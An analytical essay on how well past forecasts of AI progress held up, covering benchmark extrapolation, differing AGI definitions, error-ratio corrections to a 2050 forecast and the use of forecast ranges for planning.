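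The forecasters have changed direction more than once. During 2025 they moved their expected dates later. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November he and his colleagues all thought that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes this quickly, but a forecast from this group can be out of date within months.

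### Why so many people were too slow

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI at least as much as specialists did, so the cause can't be peculiar to specialists. One likely cause is how people read benchmark scores. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

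Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% to 8% at six-month intervals. It is easy to look at the last gain and expect another four points each time. But the odds of solving a problem, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), have roughly doubled at each step, from 0.020 to 0.042 to 0.087. If they go on doubling, the result is very different:

| Months after the 8% score | Adding four points each time | Doubling the odds each time |
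|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 15% |
| 12 | 16% | 26% |
| 18 | 20% | 41% |
| 24 | 24% | 58% |
| 30 | 28% | 74% |

The two forecasts are so close after six months that the result would barely favour either, but after two and a half years they are 46 points apart. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a benchmark on which scores rose only from 0% to 5% over four years, which misled people about what would come next.

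Curve-reading doesn't explain everything, though. On MATH, the Hypermind forecasters expected the odds of solving a problem to double in the first year. The odds rose almost fourteenfold, then little more than doubled the year after. No smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted Minerva's score. A score in the steep part of the curve also won't necessarily rise quickly to the top. Some of AI Digest's forecasters assumed it would on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecasts were too high.

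Progress also sped up. In early 2025, Todd explains, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. Superforecasters may have had a further handicap because they built their records on political questions, where expecting little to change usually works well.

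People also choose which benchmarks to forecast. Once AI has nearly mastered a test, researchers write a harder one, so forecasters mostly face tests that AI is currently failing. AI companies have a strong incentive to improve on those tests. Steady gains on benchmarks could therefore exaggerate how quickly AI is becoming useful. Prieto wrote in 2023 that the Metaculus results were consistent with such a gap, but he doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress. The idea fits the evidence less well now, because forecasters have recently underestimated revenue and use at work as well.

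A better reading of benchmark scores might have helped little with forecasts about mathematics, because no benchmark tracked progress toward solving a famous open problem. Todd had followed the scores closely and was more optimistic than most of the panel. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, but a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026.

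## How the record bears on forecasts for the coming decades

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they also define human-level AI differently.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the specialists on its standing panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, their median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters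 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The specialists' date of 2050 for an even chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance they assign to that gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even chance at around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians.

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI systems doing research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, there would be an AI that could automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually every task.

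Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

His co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Hassabis has used a much more demanding definition than Legg's. In January he said AGI would need every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as the physical skills of elite athletes (quoted in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026).

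### What the definitions explain

The definition of a milestone can change its forecast date by decades, even when the same researchers answer. In the December 2024 survey, two descriptions of machines that can do all human work led to forecasts of 2042 and 2098. Easier definitions help explain the early dates on Metaculus, where the median was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. In 2020 it was about 2070.

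Different definitions don't explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the specialist panel. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily meet the panel's performance standard for AGI. Anyone who gives such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 should give the panel's AGI at least a similar chance of arriving soon afterwards, allowing some time for the cost to fall and for the panel to agree that it qualifies. The specialists' answers, however, imply a chance of about 20% by 2039.

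Some of that gap comes from timing, because the panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the report helped move Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. But even his earlier date was far from the panel's.

The disagreement between DeepMind founders Legg and Hassabis is larger when their definitions of AGI are taken into account. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition also requires an athletic robot, so it should be met later still, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He may be using an easier definition than he did in January, when he thought AGI was five to ten years away.

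Specialists also disagree when the target is clear. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the most confident quarter of specialists gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

### The argument from track record

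A reader faced with such different dates might look at how earlier forecasts turned out and correct the new ones. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Past forecasts about AI were wrong in a known direction.
2. Similar people are making today's forecasts with similar methods.
3. The errors in forecasts that have come due are a guide to the errors in forecasts that haven't.

If all three hold, forecasters should shift today's dates in the opposite direction to past errors. Sceptics and enthusiasts both argue this way. Muehlhauser had often encountered the view that current dates are probably too early because AI was repeatedly over-hyped, while Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests that current dates are probably too late.

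People can disagree about what the record implies for the coming decades because the errors ran both ways. Researchers put the mathematics milestones decades too late, while forecasts for driverless cars and laundry robots were too early. Even a single group of forecasters, recruited by AI Digest, made both kinds of error, expecting too little of AI on a cybersecurity test in 2025 and too much on a test of fixing software bugs. Epoch AI suggests that many of them thought labs would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these might attract scrutiny. That would be a mistake about how companies behave, so a general correction for underestimating AI could have improved the forecast but would not have addressed the cause of the error.

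Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because the field's early optimism had visibly failed. Anyone who later moved experts' predicted dates later to allow for hype may have been adjusting for optimism the experts had already given up. Todd identified two reasons his own forecasts had predicted progress that was too slow, and had fixed both by the end of 2025. He says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

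The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly such a correction can go out of date. In January 2026 the team expected AI to be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. In February the team calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than during 2027. The team expected progress to slow further, not counting any contribution from AI itself. By November that contribution appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario.

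Even a consistent direction of error would be weak evidence if most of the results had the same cause. Suppose *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always go the same way. For estimating an average error, they are worth about as much as this many independent results:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Large language models account for more than half of the milestones reached among the 32 in the 2016 survey, which suggests that the results are correlated. Nobody has measured the average correlation between them (ρ), but if it were 0.2, the 32 results would carry about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. With so few, three or four errors in the same direction could easily happen by chance.

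### Similar people and similar methods

The premise that today's forecasters resemble earlier ones is partly true of surveys of AI researchers, but much less true of the forecasts that now get the most attention. The 2016 respondents answered a whole set of questions quickly, whereas Lifland and colleagues compare several models with one another. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased systems and have a commercial interest in how people view them. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously.

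A forecast based on a model can be wrong because one of the model's assumptions is wrong. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using several comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated when developers would have that much, with a median date of 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

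Over ten years, efficiency multiplies by about 14 at 30% growth a year and by about 59,000 at 200%. Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model, and she had relied mainly on one study of image recognition.

Replacing one number would fix her model. Adjusting her final date by an average of past errors would instead keep the faulty number and distort the parts she got right. According to the article, her date is about twenty years too late, but that estimate is based on newer forecasts, since AGI hasn't arrived.

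### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly a test of whether people who forecast the near future well differ from others in their views of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

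Given this result, readers can't simply find the people with the best recent scores and adopt their view of the century. But the result doesn't show that skill at short-range forecasting is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions enough to hide a weak relationship, most of the questions weren't about AI, and the participants were estimating risks, not dates for AGI.

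The next useful test is in 2030. Specialists gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, both groups will look bad, the superforecasters much more so.

### Correcting a forecast of 2050

A simple way to apply the record is to divide the time a past milestone took by the time experts expected it to take, then multiply a new forecast's waiting time by that ratio. The panel's conditional median of 2050 is 24 years away as of spring 2026.

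In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, 29 years later. It took 1.75 years, or 0.06 times as long as forecast. Applying that ratio to a forecast of 2050, which is 24 years away, shortens the wait to about a year and a half and moves the date to 2027. Herbert Simon's 1957 chess forecast took four times as long as he expected to come true. Applying that ratio instead moves 2050 to 2122, 95 years later than the first corrected date.

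Those are extreme cases, but less extreme ones still give very different dates:

| Milestone used for the correction | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major open mathematics problem (2024 survey) | 29 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 2027 |
| Putnam mathematics contest (2016 survey) | 35 | 9.5 | 0.27 | 2032 |
| Outrunning the fastest people over 5 km (2016 survey) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2050 |
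| Folding laundry like shop staff (2016 survey) | 5.5 | At least 10.5 | At least 1.9 | 2072 or later |
| World chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 | 40 | 4 | 2122 |

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The arithmetic mean of the five ratios gives a date of about 2061, while the geometric mean, which is commonly used for ratios, gives about 2042. Choosing five other milestones would give different dates.

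Choosing the right ratio requires knowing whether AGI is more like a mathematics problem or more like laundry, and much of the experts' disagreement is about that question. The record better supports widening the range of forecasts than moving the central date. Applying the ratios from the 2016 survey's three milestones alone to a forecast of 2050 gives a range from 2032 to 2072 or later, which is wider than the panel's own middle range of 2039 to 2065.

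### Rival readings of the record

The case for moving forecast dates earlier is strongest for what software will be able to do in the next few years. Specialists, superforecasters and the public have all tended to underestimate benchmark scores since 2021. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. Applying the same rule to Hassabis's two to three years gives two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035. But the rule comes from only 18 months of forecasts, so it may not work for forecasts several years ahead.

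Some people who expect rapid progress still think the newest forecast dates are too early. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also points out that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone is reached.

Other critics would ignore expert dates altogether. They have good grounds, since nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI and rewording a question can move the answer by half a century. Critics also say that experts always put human-level AI about the same number of years away. Legg is an exception. In a late 2011 blog post, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028 for minimal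 AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg's forecast became much bolder because he kept the same figure for 15 years. A 50% chance by the end of 2028 was equivalent to about 4% a year in 2011, but about 26% a year by September 2026. He may also have made the target easier by specifying *minimal* AGI. And he is one forecaster among many, so a success would be little evidence about experts in general.

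Critics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. Marcus writes that AGI won't arrive this decade and that "we [are] not even close". He could well be right about the date under Hassabis's January definition, which requires athletic robots. But Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

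Others accept early dates for the technology but expect its effects to come slowly. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. In 2024 Legg himself said that AGI might come soon but that practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that enormous real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

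The experience of hospitals and offices supports forecasts that AI will spread slowly. That experience is less relevant to a superhuman AI researcher, because the lab that builds one can use it the same day without needing a regulator, an insurer or a sceptical customer to agree. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on what happens inside a few companies. If it is right, capabilities could advance a long way while most workplaces still look normal.

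Most specialists expect AI to have large effects eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them where AI would stand by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, which is comparable to electricity, and 35% to the two levels above it, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30% to levels below electricity.

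### Ranges for planning

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should use long-range forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. A single date encourages people to prepare for only one future. Writing about 2027, Zvi similarly calls a plan bad if it assumes there is more time or would fail if the crucial events took longer.

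A wide range can still be useful if it rules something out. A child who started school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039. On the specialists' figures, there is about a one in five chance that AGI will exist by then and about a one in five chance that it won't exist this century. With those odds, it makes little sense to design her education around either outcome. In 1977, by contrast, the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought progress would take "five to 500 years", an honest range but too wide to have helped a school plan.

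Planners can also agree in advance on what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slower scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI labs are best placed to measure that automation, but they may not want to publish the figure if their competitors don't.

The same authors think policy on jobs and education can mostly respond to effects as they appear, while safety measures have to track what AI can do. Waiting for effects seems right for unemployment benefits, which a government can change within months. It is more doubtful for professions such as radiology, where training takes more than a decade.

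Forecasts would be more useful to planners if they were conditional. A minister cannot tell from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 whether a particular law would change the odds. Asking experts for the probability with and without the law would at least show what effect they expect it to have.

### Reading a new forecast

Anyone using a forecast should first find out exactly what has to happen for it to come true and who will decide whether it has. Even careful organisations can define a milestone inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute's main text compares AGI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but its footnote refers to "the top human performance", a higher standard. The forecast should also give separate dates for when a machine will be able to do a task and when people will widely use it for that task.

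A forecast range should come with the probability that the event never happens, or doesn't happen this century. Without the accompanying 80% probability, the panel's forecast of 2050 looks about seven years more optimistic than it is. Answers to at least two wordings of the question also help, because any gap between them is part of the uncertainty.

Comparing any forecast with a simple trend is useful, because individual participants in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat one. But forecasting from a trend still requires judgement. In spring 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo changed two estimates behind his forecast of AI that could replace a company's software engineers. He lowered the length of tasks such an AI would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. He also cut his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double,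 from 5.5 months to four.

If the trend holds steady, those changes move the date it reaches the target from about May 2031 to about June 2029. This calculation starts from the task length of 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026 and takes a working year as 2,000 hours. His own median was earlier, in mid-2028, because his model also allows progress to speed up.

By August his team thought the method had "huge weaknesses". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would be. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. When two reasonable trends give different dates, a forecaster should report both.
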